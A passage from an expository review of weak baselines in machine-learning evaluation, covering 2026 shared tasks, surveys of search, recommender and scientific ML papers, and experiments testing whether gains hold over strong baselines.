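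The team that tied with GPT-4.1 used GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, and a search step that fetched facts about the region in question. Results differed between languages. The best-ranked teams beat GPT-4.1 by 14 points when answering in Irish and by 10 when answering in Basque. When they answered the questions about Ireland and the Basque Country in English, GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher than all of them. Specialised work seems to have helped most in languages that the general model handled badly.

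In the same contest's multiple-choice track, three of the twelve ranked teams beat GPT-4.1's 92.69%. The winner scored 94.81% with a pipeline that took votes across regions and had three copies of a language model debate the remaining disagreements.

Specialised systems gained more in a contest on comparing stories. Given the summary of one story, a system had to choose which of two others was more similar to it. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026) reports 67% accuracy for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with a simple prompt. Of 44 entries, 23 scored higher and 21 lower. The winner reached 78% by taking majority votes over repeated answers and treating the harder cases separately. The organisers estimate that a single human annotator would score about the same.

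But the organisers had built the test to be hard for language models. In a pilot, models had done nearly as well as people, so the organisers gave each set of stories to two commercial models and kept only the sets on which the two disagreed. On each remaining set, one model was right and the other wrong, so the two averaged 50%. A plain prompt would have scored much higher on unfiltered stories, and the pipelines would have had less room to improve on it.

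Some simple methods did very well even on this test. The team in eighth place used an off-the-shelf model, with no training, to turn each story into a list of numbers and then chose the closer of the two candidates. It scored 73.5%. In a second track, every system had to compare stories this way. The ready-made model e5 scored 66.75%, higher than 19 of the 27 entries. The winner scored 72%, only 21 more correct answers out of 400. The winning system also used a ready-made model, from Google, after extracting the course of the plot from each summary.

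### Contests that specialised systems won clearly

In another 2026 SemEval task, systems read reviews and rated each opinion from 1 to 9 for how positive and how excited it was. In some subtasks, they also had to extract the phrases that expressed the opinion. *SemEval-2026 Task 3* (Yu, Becker and colleagues, 2026) used two baselines for the reviews. One was Kimi K2 Thinking, a large Chinese model, with a one-shot prompt. The other was the smaller Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned (trained further) on the task's own examples.

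The task had 26 rankings for the reviews, covering different languages, subjects and subtasks, and the winner of each beat both baselines. When rating opinions in English restaurant reviews, the best team had a typical error of 1.10, against 2.15 for Kimi. When systems also had to extract the phrases, the best score was 0.70 out of 1, against Kimi's 0.49, and at least 18 of the 22 teams beat Kimi. The main exception to the teams' advantage over Kimi was Tatar, which has little training data. The average team's rating error there was 1.95, slightly worse than Kimi's 1.94.

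A prompted model is at a disadvantage in such a task because it has no information about the annotators' habits. The scoring program gave credit only for phrases that exactly matched the annotators' choice. In the organisers' example, a system gets no credit for extracting "friendly" when the annotators marked "always friendly". A system can learn these conventions from labelled examples. The team that won the English extraction rankings also prompted a general model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, but first used BM25 to find similar reviews in the training data and added them to the prompt.

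Specialised systems also did better at coreference resolution, which means finding all the words in a text that refer to the same person or thing. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2026) gives these scores on the official measure, an F1 averaged over texts in many languages:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| CorPipe, seven specialised models combined | 77.11 |
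| Best fine-tuned language model | 74.32 |
| Baseline | 54.54 |
| Leading commercial model with examples in its prompt | 46.19 |

The winner beat the baseline by 22.6 points, but the baseline is a system from 2021, so the 2.8-point gap between the first two rows is a fairer measure of what specialised design added. *CorPipe at CRAC 2026* (2026) describes the winner as an ensemble of the best seven of ten trained models. The runner-up among the teams was a version of Google's Gemma 3 fine-tuned for the task, and its paper, *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026* (2026), argues that general language models have largely caught up with specialised systems. This seems right for fine-tuned models, but the commercial model, which learned only from examples in its prompt, scored eight points below the baseline.

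Combining many models also worked well in a SemEval contest in which systems answered the last question in a conversation, using passages that the organisers supplied. According to *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), the team's system had seven language models each answer under two prompts, and a smaller model then chose among the answers. The team came first of 26, scoring 0.7827 against 0.6390 for the best baseline. In the team's own tests, the ensemble also did better than any of the seven models alone.

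In the same contest, a plain prompt did poorly even for a team that was strong at retrieval. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a system that came second of 38 at finding the right passages but, using a zero-shot prompt, 23rd of 26 at answering from supplied passages. The team attributes the low rank mainly to the system making no allowance for questions that the passages could not answer.

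*SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) describes a contest on detecting polarising posts in 22 languages. The organisers' baseline was LaBSE, a multilingual sentence model that they fine-tuned for each language. It tied with the winner in Persian, at 0.835, and was 0.013 behind in Hausa. The gap to the winner was about 0.05 in the median language and 0.17 in Italian. When systems also had to name the type of polarisation, such as religious or political, the gap grew to 0.19 in English and 0.29 in Italian.

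Automatic scoring can favour one kind of system, particularly in translation. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn that their early ranking may be biased towards systems that produce several translations and use a scoring model to choose one. Choosing this way can raise an elaborate system's score relative to a plain one's without giving readers a better translation. WMT, the yearly conference on machine translation, therefore bases its official ranking on human judgements.

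### What "simple" means when the baseline is a language model

A word-matching formula like BM25 is simple in that it has few parts, needs no labelled examples, runs on an ordinary computer with little processing power and gives the same result to anyone who runs it. A one-line prompt to GPT-4.1 also has few parts and needs no labelled examples, but the model behind it was trained with enormous amounts of text, computing and human feedback, and OpenAI has not published its size.

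The larger GPT-BERT baseline in BabyLM has about 120 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 8B, which is considered a small general model, has more than 60 times as many. A tie between a plain prompt and a team's elaborate pipeline therefore doesn't show that a simple system is enough for the task, because the prompt relies on a large model that its developer has already paid to train.

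This may not matter to a team with a task to solve. A prompt, like Google's order in the question-ranking contest, takes very little work and shows whether a specialised system is worth building.

A closed model is also as hard to inspect or rerun as Google's engine was, and it may have been trained on the test data. Ousidhoum and colleagues published the first part of their dataset in 2024, and in 2026 some teams got perfect scores for certain countries. The organisers suspected that newer models had been trained on the published data, and based their main results on the languages and regions they had added since. For these they had translated or adapted the old questions and collected new answers.

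Such contests also make it harder to learn why a system won. In most of them, the winner and the baseline used different language models, so the winner's lead combines the benefits of its design and of a better model. In the story contest, for example, the baseline was a small model from 2024, and a team that used only zero-shot prompting beat it by 2.5 points, scoring 69.5%. To separate the two effects, teams would need to run the same model with a plain prompt and then with the full pipeline, as RaguTeam did when it compared its ensemble with the separate models.

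Even a single-model system's score can depend on choices that look minor, such as the wording of a prompt. *The Classics at SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026) describes a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that scored 0.3072 on laptop reviews, above the Kimi baseline's 0.2795. With a differently worded prompt, the same model scored 0.2716, below the baseline. Adding a second model lowered the score slightly, from 0.3072 to 0.3024.

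### Why organisers' baselines are often weak

The scores suggest that the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B baseline was much weaker than it could have been. It lost to the prompted Kimi in 25 of the 26 review rankings, although it was trained on the task's examples and Kimi saw only one. On the laptop reviews it scored 0.1529, half the score that the Classics team got with a model slightly more than half its size. In the extraction ranking for Japanese hotel reviews, Qwen3-14B scored 0.16, while the winning team scored 0.58 with an older Qwen model half the size. That team trained one model on the data for all the languages together and used several techniques to make training more stable, which probably explains part of the difference.

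The organisers were not necessarily careless. They had to fine-tune the baseline separately for every dataset while collecting and checking the data in six languages, whereas entrants could concentrate on a few datasets and make up to 999 practice submissions. A plain baseline also helps newcomers, who start from the organisers' code, because a student can improve on it in a week more easily than on a system that took months to tune.

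Some weak baselines are old methods that organisers keep for continuity. Running the same system every year, as the coreference contest does, helps organisers tell whether a new test set is harder than the last one. But general progress in the field also widens the winner's margin over a 2021 baseline, so the margin becomes a weaker measure of the winner's own ideas.

Organisers may have another reason to avoid strong baselines, since a results table with the baseline on top can make a contest look like a failure. BabyLM's organisers accept that risk. Charpentier and colleagues write that they chose their baselines to push participants to improve on existing methods, but none of the four groups in the 100-million-word track did.

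### How often baselines win

No study seems to have counted how often baselines win across many contests. The cases above can't be used to estimate that rate because they were chosen for being informative, and people tend to remember contests like HatEval because the result is embarrassing. Even at HatEval, the baseline that always gave the same answer came first in only one of four rankings.

In the five SemEval 2026 tasks described here, the best specialised entry usually beat the organisers' baseline. It only tied on the short questions about everyday life and on detecting polarised posts in Persian. A proper count of wins would have to start from a complete list, such as all twelve tasks that SemEval ran that year. The count would be hard to interpret unless it also recorded how strong each baseline was, because the baselines ranged from the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, which usually lost even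 to a one-shot prompt, to GPT-4.1.

Published rankings are also incomplete. In the contest on everyday life, 62 teams submitted final answers, but the organisers ranked only those that wrote a paper, seven in one track and twelve in the other. Teams with poor results are probably less likely to write one, so the share of ranked teams that beat a baseline may overstate how well entrants did overall. Some exclusions are justified. *StanceEval 2026* (2026) reports that 28 teams entered its first track and 21 remained after the organisers excluded unregistered teams and any that had labelled the test data by hand or probed the scoring system for the answers. A fair count would leave out rule-breakers but include teams that did badly.

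## Surveys of published results: how often baselines are weak

In a shared task the organisers choose the baseline, but researchers writing a paper choose their own, and they usually have to beat it to get published. Several groups have counted how often published papers rely on weak baselines.

### Ten years of search papers

The best-known survey covers ad hoc retrieval, in which a system searches a fixed collection for documents relevant to a new query. Because TREC's test collections stay in use, anyone can compare a score published in 2008 with the scores of the original contest entries.

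*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) surveyed papers from two leading conferences, SIGIR (1998 to 2008) and CIKM (2004 to 2008). The survey covered 106 papers, according to *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016), which later re-examined it. Dozens of experiments showed improvements, often claimed to be statistically significant, but there was little sign that scores rose over the decade. The baselines often scored below the median entry in the original contest, and only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic entry, meaning one made without human help with the queries.

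Every paper in a field can report a real gain without the field making progress. Suppose the median contest entry had a MAP of 25. One team raises a baseline from 20 to 23, and a few years later another team raises a similar baseline from 20 to 23 with a different technique. Both gains may be significant, but neither system matches the median entry, and nobody has checked whether the two techniques work together.

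The workshop paper *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, gives more detail on a slightly larger set of 108 papers. A new system's score depended more on its baseline's score than on the year of publication. Researchers had also made 83 variants of 11 TREC collections by selecting or merging queries and documents, so many scores could not be compared directly. The exception to the pattern was a 2003 TREC web search task, on which published scores kept improving.

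One objection to using the best contest entry as the standard is that the top score among many entries is partly luck. Armstrong and colleagues reply that only the original entrants worked without hindsight, since everyone afterwards could consult the relevance judgements. Many of the baselines also scored below the median entry, to which the objection doesn't apply.

Kharazmi and colleagues found a more serious problem in the charts. TREC queries can be a short title, a title with a description, or both with a longer narrative, and longer queries give a system more information. The most prominent line on each chart marked the best contest score, which usually came from the longest queries, while many papers used only titles.

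In the charts that Kharazmi and colleagues redrew for title queries alone, published systems beat the best TREC score more than once on every collection. On two collections, most published results beat it. When a paper did not state the query length, they assumed it had used titles.

Query length also affects a comparison in the workshop paper. Armstrong and colleagues point out that Terrier, a free search program, scored 24.8 on one TREC collection, higher than all but four results published since its release in 2005. But Terrier's run took its queries from titles and descriptions, which gave it an advantage over any published run that used titles alone.

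The correction weakens the original conclusion, which Lin quotes, that there was "no evidence that ad-hoc retrieval technology has improved" in a decade or more. But Kharazmi and colleagues agree that many baselines were weak, even when they looked at title queries alone.

They also checked whether the habit had changed since 2009. Among SIGIR's 2010 to 2012 papers, they found seven that proposed new ways of diversifying search results, so that a query with several meanings gets results for each, and that used a suitable TREC collection. They divided the range of contest scores into three equal bands. Of the baselines in the seven papers, 44% fell in the bottom band, 56% in the middle one and none in the top one. The sample is tiny (the percentages fit four and five baselines out of nine), and few contest runs reached the top band either (10 of 71).

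Scores might also have stayed flat because search engines had reached the limit of what the collections can measure. Trotman and Keeler tested this in *Ad Hoc IR* (2011), using queries for which two people had judged the documents separately. They put the documents the second person had judged relevant in random order, scored that ranking against the first person's judgements, and averaged the scores over 10,000 orders. BM25 often scored about as well as the second person.

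The evidence for a limit on scores is thin, because some of the query sets had only four or five queries and people did much better than BM25 on one of the larger sets. Even if the limit exists, it would explain only why the best scores stopped rising, not why researchers compared their systems with baselines below the median.

### Lin's essay and the Robust04 survey

Lin returned to the subject in 2018, when neural ranking models had become fashionable. Besides the paper whose model only matched a tuned BM25 with RM3, Lin examined a second unnamed paper. It compared its neural models with two versions of BM25, which scored 23.8 and 25.0, and called these baselines "very strong". The best neural model scored 27.2. Lin's tuned BM25 scored 25.3 on the same split of the queries, and adding RM3 raised it to 29.9. Lin concedes that the paper's main experiments used another collection.

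Lin blames the incentives and doesn't accuse anyone of cheating. Tuning the baseline carefully makes a new system's gain look smaller and therefore harder to publish, so a researcher who adopts a higher standard alone will publish less than colleagues who don't. Lin prefers the custom in language research of copying the results table from the previous best paper and adding a row, which keeps the strongest earlier results in view.

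Lin says the essay could show only that weak baselines still existed. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed papers that used the same test collection, Robust04, to find out how common they were. Lin was one of the four researchers, and the group released its data so that others could check the count.

They searched 11 conferences and journals from 2005 to 2018, added a few papers from other searches, and examined 130 papers, of which 109 gave usable scores. From each paper they took the proposed method's highest score and the best baseline's score. They compared these scores with the entries in the original 2004 contest, where the median title-only run scored 25.8 and the best run 33.3, and with RM3 at the default settings of Anserini, a free search toolkit. The last column of the table is the difference between the other two.

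| | All 109 papers | 18 neural papers | 91 other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline below the median 2004 entry | 36 (33%) | 8 (44%) | 28 (31%) |
| Best result below the median 2004 entry | 25 (23%) | 4 (22%) | 21 (23%) |
| Best result below untuned RM3 | 65 (60%) | 12 (67%) | 53 (58%) |
| Best result above the best 2004 entry | 6 (6%) | 0 | 6 (7%) |

In the third row, the best result in 60% of papers was lower than the score of untuned RM3, which anyone can run with free software. A paper's baseline normally scores lower than its new method, so at least 60% of the baselines were probably below untuned RM3 too. The figure in the first row is only 33% because the standard there is more lenient: the median of a contest held up to 14 years earlier.

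The counting rules were also lenient. Yang and colleagues took each paper's highest score under any realistic conditions, which could include longer queries, while the median came from title queries. Kharazmi and colleagues found the same problem in the earlier charts, but here it favours the papers.

The table gives little support to Lin's suggestion that hype made neural ranking especially prone to exaggerated claims. Eight of the 18 neural papers used weak baselines, compared with the five or six expected if they had done so as often as the other papers. With so few papers, that difference could easily be chance. Using weak baselines seems to have been a habit in search research generally that carried over into the neural papers.

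The highest score in the survey was 36.86, from a 2009 paper on reciprocal rank fusion, a simple formula for merging the rankings of several systems. Nothing published in the following nine years came close, and the best comparable neural score was 32.78. The 2009 score was also 3.5 points above the best entry of 2004, which suggests that Robust04 still had room for improvement.

### Recommender systems

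Research on recommending films, products or articles had similar problems. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 papers, published at four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, that used neural networks to pick a short list of items for each user. They could reproduce the results of only seven, because the others lacked working code or usable data.

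They then compared the seven neural methods with simple ones, mostly nearest-neighbour methods, which recommend items that similar users liked or that resemble what the user already liked. They tried 35 settings for each simple method. Six of the seven often lost to the simple methods. On data from the review site Epinions, one did worse than simply recommending the most popular items to every user.

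The seventh neural method beat the simple methods by 10% to 20%. Against a tuned linear model from 2011, its lead shrank to at most 5%, and on one large dataset the two were practically equal on nDCG@100, the measure both had been tuned for. An extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and Cremonesi, 2019), reports that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

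Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues also describe how weak baselines spread. Neural collaborative filtering, a well-known method from 2017, became a standard baseline for later neural methods. In the group's tests, it lost to nearest neighbours on one dataset and to the linear model on the other. A new method can therefore beat it and still be worse than techniques that are years older, and researchers who compare neural methods only with one another won't notice.

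Some cases had faults besides weak baselines. In two of the seven, the released code used the test data to choose how long to train the neural network. In another, the test set the researchers had shared contained many more popular items than a random sample would. The new method beat every baseline by a wide margin on that test set, but did about as well as the list of popular items on a random split. Rerunning the code exposed these problems, which would be hard to spot by reading the papers.

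The habit seems to have lasted. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) examined newer systems that try to infer what a user is looking for. Most of the baselines in those papers were recent neural models, and only a few papers included older methods. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) surveyed 51 papers from a conference track for repeating earlier work. Such papers have made research more transparent, but they mostly kept the usual experimental conventions and seldom questioned them.

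### Machine learning in the sciences

The survey that found the highest share of weak baselines is from physics. Partial differential equations describe how fluids move. Standard programs solve them accurately but slowly, so many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the solutions faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 articles that compared the speed of such a network with a standard method for fluid-related equations. The network beat the standard method in 76 of them, and 60 of those (79%) used a weak baseline.

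They counted a baseline as weak if it broke either of two rules. The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method must be efficient for the equation being solved. The first rule matters because any standard solver can run many times faster on a coarser grid, with some loss of accuracy. A researcher who compares a rough neural solution with a very precise standard one is mostly measuring the time the standard solver spends on the extra precision.

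The largest reported speed-ups came from articles with weak baselines. In McGreivy and Hakim's list, every article that reported a speed-up of 100 times or more broke at least one rule for fair comparison. Among the 14 articles with a fair comparison, the largest stated speed-up was four to five times. Nine of the ten most cited articles had weak baselines.

When a judgement was uncertain, McGreivy and Hakim usually decided in the article's favour. They also repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, which beat the neural network in seven.

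Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, looked at a wider range of sciences. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had presented a deep learning method. An AI model, Claude Opus 5, then wrote a baseline for each task. It could not use pretrained networks and had 30 minutes of running time on an ordinary processor. The score was the share of the published method's gain over a trivial guess that the baseline recovered:

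$$\frac{\text{baseline}-\text{trivial guess}}{\text{published method}-\text{trivial guess}}$$

If the trivial guess is right 50% of the time, the baseline 88% and the published method 90%, the baseline recovers 95% of the published method's gain over the trivial guess. The median share recovered across the 36 tasks was 95.5%. The baseline equalled or beat the published method on 12 tasks and recovered less than half of the gain on six.

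These results are less damning than those for fluid equations, since the published method still won on two thirds of the tasks. They may also overstate how well simple baselines do. The instructions for most tasks included the published score, which gave the model a target. Some baselines also weren't very simple, because 47 of the 157 working programs used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. The tasks came only from studies with public data, so Ellington and colleagues do not treat them as a sample of the whole literature.

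### Language models and agents

Reviews of recent work on language models are narrower than the Robust04 survey, but some describe the same habit. Agentic memory systems, for example, help a language model remember long conversations by extracting facts, summarising them and updating a stored record. The usual baseline is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches the raw conversation and gives the best passages to the model.

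Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, reviewed 14 earlier studies and found that several had weakened the RAG baseline. Some split the conversation into large chunks, some retrieved very few passages, and some left out reranking. When Bao and colleagues ran RAG with reranking, it came first among the memory systems in six of seven settings. Their tests suggest that the faults were not equally serious. Leaving out reranking lowered the score by about 4 points and retrieving a single passage lowered it by about 12, but chunk size made no significant difference within the range they tried.

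A baseline can also be too weak because researchers choose the wrong simple method. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a language model discuss a question before answering. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compared five such systems with two simpler ways of using one copy. When the single copy answered directly, the debating systems did better in 34 of 45 comparisons. They did not consistently beat a single copy told to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), and two of the five beat it on only one of nine datasets. The original papers on two of the systems left out the chain-of-thought comparison, but the other three included it, so omission is only part of the explanation.

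Sometimes the baseline is an earlier version of the same model. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers on improving a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The replicators did not find the reported gains. They attributed this to the papers' scores for the models before this training, which were much lower than those reported elsewhere.

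Other reviews show that readers often lack the information to judge a comparison. *The novelty exposed* (2026) checked the technical reports of 40 open-weight language models. Of the five items it scored, 24 reports met none and no report met more than three. Researchers often presented something as new without testing what it added. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi, 2026) found that none of eight papers introducing benchmarks for AI agents reported the cost of running the models. Without the cost, it is hard to say whether a complex agent is worth using over a simple one.

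A small improvement is weak evidence even when the baseline is strong. *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a 2026 audit, found 227 papers that used one language model to score the answers of others. Seventeen of the reported improvements were on MT-Bench, a test with 80 items, and all 17 were too small for a test of that size to detect reliably. A language model extracted the details from the papers, and its extractions matched human checks about 88% of the time.

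Papers written by AI systems also appear to use weak baselines. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that many of these papers compare a new method mainly with older or easier baselines. One paper on data cleaning did not cite a very similar existing method or test against it.

### What a count of papers can and can't show

One paper with a weak baseline might be an oversight, but when 36 out of 109 have one, reviewers and readers seem to have accepted the practice. The percentages are hard to compare across fields because each group set its own standard. Yang and colleagues compared baselines with a contest median, while McGreivy and Hakim, as specialists, judged whether each comparison was fair. The gap between 33% and 79% therefore doesn't mean that physicists were more careless than search researchers.

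Some papers also don't aim at higher scores. A researcher who makes a search engine faster may reasonably use a modest baseline and only need to show that the results haven't become worse. Armstrong and colleagues counted 18 of 108 papers that were about something other than better results or made no clear claim. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this issue but give no such breakdown for Robust04. If the same share of their papers had other aims, and all of those had baselines below the median and best results below untuned RM3, weak baselines and results would still be common among the rest. The share with a baseline below the median would fall from 33% to about 20%, and the share with a best result below untuned RM3 would fall from 60% to about 52%.

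Surveys can count only published results. Of the 82 articles on fluid equations, only four reported that the neural network did worse than the baseline. McGreivy and Hakim argue that many failures go unpublished. If so, the literature is too optimistic for that reason as well as because of weak baselines. Surveys can also become outdated. The Robust04 survey covered papers up to 2018, just before researchers began using BERT widely for ranking, and Lin later changed his view of neural ranking.

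A weak baseline is poor evidence of whether a paper's idea is good. In 2016, researchers tested a neural ranking model called DRMM on Robust04 against a BM25 baseline that scored 25.5, about the contest median. DRMM scored 27.9, which was still below untuned RM3, so by the survey's standards the paper showed very little. Yet when Yang and colleagues added five neural models to a tuned RM3 baseline, DRMM was the only one that improved it significantly.

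## Experiments that strengthen the baseline

Researchers have to rerun experiments to learn what the results would have been with stronger baselines, because counting the weak ones doesn't show this. Some have added a new technique to a strong system instead of a weak one. Others have properly tuned an old method that had lost to newer ones.

### Why gains don't add up

Researchers call a technique additive if the gain it brings to a weak baseline also appears when they add it to a strong one. The gain often doesn't appear when the strong baseline already uses the same evidence of relevance. Suppose a query contains the word "doctor" and the only relevant document says "physician". Plain word matching ranks the document fourth, so the average precision is 0.25. A table of related words moves it up to second, raising the score to 0.5. RM3, which adds words from the first results to the query,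 might also pick up "physician" and move the document to second. Each technique gains 0.25 on its own, but using both may still leave the document second because they supply the same information.

Sometimes the formulas themselves overlap. Trotman, Puurula and Burgess (2014), in *Improvements to BM25 and Language Models Examined*, warn against combining IDF with collection smoothing, a standard step in query-likelihood formulas. Smoothing mixes a word's frequency in the document with its frequency in the whole collection, mainly so that a missing word doesn't reduce the score to zero. It also gives more weight to matches on rare words, as IDF does.

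In 2009, Armstrong and colleagues used Indri, a research search engine, to test whether the gains from different search techniques add up. According to Kharazmi and colleagues, the experiment combined common techniques such as stemming (treating "bank" and "banks" as the same word), removing very common words, expanding the query and ranking documents higher when the query words appear close together. The gains did add up on average, but the size of each one depended on which other techniques were in use. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that researchers had to confirm this case by case, and suggested testing every new technique on a range of configurations.

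In their workshop paper, Armstrong and colleagues argue that even a significant gain over a poor baseline should not be enough for publication, because it doesn't prove that the method would help a competitive system.

### Six diversification methods on 71 systems

The Indri test used old techniques on one search engine. Kharazmi and colleagues tested whether newer techniques behaved the same way on many systems. They chose six methods that diversify search results to cover a query's different meanings, and applied them to the top 100 documents of each of 71 baseline runs from TREC's web search contests of 2009 to 2011. As far as the researchers could tell from the teams' reports, none of these runs already used diversification.

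Three of the methods use only the documents, for example by preferring a document that differs from those already chosen. The other three need a list of the query's subtopics. Kharazmi and colleagues ran these three once with TREC's own subtopics and once with subtopics from the Open Directory Project, a web directory. TREC's subtopics come from the relevance judgements, so no real search engine would have them, and the runs that use them show the best that the methods could do.

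They counted how many runs each method significantly improved in the same weak, medium and strong bands they had used to check published baselines. They measured improvement with α-nDCG@20, a version of nDCG that gives a document less credit for a subtopic that higher-ranked documents already cover.

| Methods | Weak runs improved (of 19) | Medium runs improved (of 42) | Strong runs improved (of 10) |
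|---|---|---|---|
| Three methods with TREC's subtopics | 89–95% | 45–69% | 0–30% |
| The same three with directory subtopics | 21–26% | 0–5% | 0% |
| Three methods without subtopics | 0–42% | 2–17% | 0% |

With TREC's subtopics, the methods improved nearly every weak run but few of the strong ones, and they did no significant harm. Several other variants made between 20% and 80% of the strong runs significantly worse. A researcher who tested one of the methods on only a few weak runs could easily have published a significant gain for a technique that makes a good search engine worse.

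Kharazmi and colleagues found that testing a method on many weak baselines instead of one helps only a little in predicting its effect on strong ones. The more weak runs a method improved, the fewer strong runs it harmed (a correlation of −0.72 across nine variants). But they could make a prediction about the strong runs only when a method improved at least three quarters of the weak ones, and then only that it probably wouldn't make the strong runs worse.

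The strong runs had room for improvement that the diversification methods missed. Kharazmi and colleagues tested this by using the relevance judgements to put each run's 100 documents in the best possible order. These ideal rankings were on average 24% better than the diversified ones, for strong runs as well as weak.

The same pattern appeared in Twitter search. Another group had used tree kernels, the technique behind KeLP's contest entries, to rerank the results of 30 systems from a 2012 TREC contest, with an average gain of 5%. When Kharazmi and colleagues broke down the published scores, they found that the weaker systems almost always improved, the stronger ones never improved significantly, and some of the strongest became significantly worse in two of the three versions of the experiment.

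### Tuning the technique for each baseline

Akcay, Altingovde and colleagues (2017), in *On the Additivity and Weak Baselines for Search Result Diversification Research*, repeated the diversification experiment and then reached a different conclusion. They used the same 71 runs and TREC's subtopics. One of the methods, xQuAD, builds the new ranking one document at a time, and scores each remaining document *d* for a query *q* as

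$$(1-\lambda)\,P(d\mid q)+\lambda\sum_i P(q_i\mid q)\,P(d\mid q_i)\prod_{d_j\in S}\bigl(1-P(d_j\mid q_i)\bigr)$$

The first term is the document's relevance to the query as a whole. The second adds up its relevance to each subtopic *q*ᵢ, giving less weight to subtopics that the documents already chosen, *S*, cover well. The parameter λ sets the balance between the two terms. At λ = 0 the original ranking is unchanged, and at λ = 1 only the second term counts.

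Kharazmi and colleagues used λ = 0.9 for every run because that value did best across the training runs. This gives the original system's output a weight of only 0.1, which is reasonable when that system is poor but wastes most of the information a good system provides. Akcay and colleagues instead chose λ separately for each run, trying values in steps of 0.01 on four fifths of the queries and testing on the rest. The best values varied widely, and fewer than a quarter of them were between 0.9 and 1.

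| xQuAD on the ten strong runs | Significantly improved |
|---|---|
| Kharazmi and colleagues, λ = 0.9 | 1 |
| Akcay and colleagues, λ = 0.9 | 3 |
| λ tuned for each run | 7 |
| Best λ for each run, chosen with hindsight | 8 |
| λ tuned for each run, but with BM25 scores in the first term | 3 |

The last row covers a difference that Akcay and colleagues learned about by writing to the earlier group. Kharazmi and colleagues had used BM25 scores for the first term of the formula instead of each system's own document scores. On a strong run, this replaces a good ranking method with a simpler one before diversification. One strong run scored 0.548 before diversification. With tuned λ, it rose to 0.592 using its own scores and fell to 0.536 using BM25 scores.

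Akcay and colleagues therefore blame much of the original failure on how the technique was set up, and conclude that additivity is achievable with careful tuning. They tested only the methods that had TREC's subtopics, which is the most favourable case, so their evidence doesn't show that tuning would help the variants that had harmed the strong runs. On the second measure, which had eight strong runs, tuning raised the number of significant gains only from one to three.

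Both experiments also have a flaw, because their weak and strong runs came mostly from different years. Nine of the ten strong runs came from the 2011 contest, while 16 of the 19 weak runs came from 2009 and none from 2011. Each year had its own 50 queries, so part of the difference between weak and strong runs may be due to how hard the queries were. Comparing weak and strong runs from the same year would have been a cleaner test.

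### Neural models on top of a tuned baseline

Yang and colleagues took the question to neural ranking on Robust04, the TREC collection they had also used for their survey. They began with Lin's tuned BM25 with RM3, which had matched or beaten the neural models in two unnamed papers, and reran it with slightly better code. They then took five neural models from MatchZoo, a free toolkit, and let each one rerank the results. The final score of a document was a mixture:

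$$\text{score}=\alpha\cdot\text{score}_{\text{neural}}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{score}_{\text{RM3}}$$

Although setting α to 0 removes the neural model's influence, a model that adds nothing could still do harm, because the researchers had to choose α on one group of queries and apply it to another, and a value that helped the first group could hurt the second. They trained the models only on TREC's relevance judgements for 249 queries, and divided the queries in the same two ways as the papers that Lin had examined. The table gives MAP.

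| Added to BM25 with RM3 | Two-part split | Five-part split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.87 | 30.33 |
| DSSM | 29.93 | 30.26 |
| CDSSM | 29.88 | 29.95 |
| DRMM | 31.26 | 31.52 |
| KNRM | 30.33 | 30.36 |
| DUET | 30.21 | 30.51 |

Only DRMM made a significant difference, with a p-value of 0.0032 (Yang and colleagues don't say for which split). It remains significant after correcting for the ten comparisons in the table. DRMM originally gained 2.4 points over a weaker baseline. Over the strong baseline it gained 1.2 or 1.4 points, about half as much.

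For the other four models, the change ranged from −0.38 to +0.46 points. If DRMM's p-value belongs to the five-part split, the standard error is about 0.4 points, and a test that precise can reliably detect a true gain of about 1.1 points. The four models may therefore have helped slightly, but the test would probably have detected a gain as large as DRMM's.

DRMM's being the one to succeed is a little surprising. Of the five models, it is the most like BM25, since it explicitly uses how often a word occurs and how rare it is. If overlap were the whole explanation, DRMM should have added the least to a word-matching baseline, but the models designed mainly to match meanings added almost nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest that a few hundred judged queries may not be enough to train such models. In that case, the models would not have learned to use their different kind of evidence.

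Yang and colleagues list several limits of their own experiment:

- They tested MatchZoo's versions of the models, so a better implementation might do better.
- Five models can't represent the whole field, though the researchers consider them typical.
- Adding two scores together is a crude way to combine them, and other methods might work better. Dropping the RM3 score entirely made the results significantly worse.
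- Companies can train on enormous logs of what users clicked, which might change the result.

They also considered whether cutting long documents short had handicapped the models. Four of the five models used only about the first 500 words of a document, but most documents in the collection are shorter than that, and results changed little once the limit was above 200 words.

### Old methods with better settings

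The researchers in the experiments above strengthened the system to which they added a new technique. Others have retuned an old method and compared it with the newer methods that replaced it.

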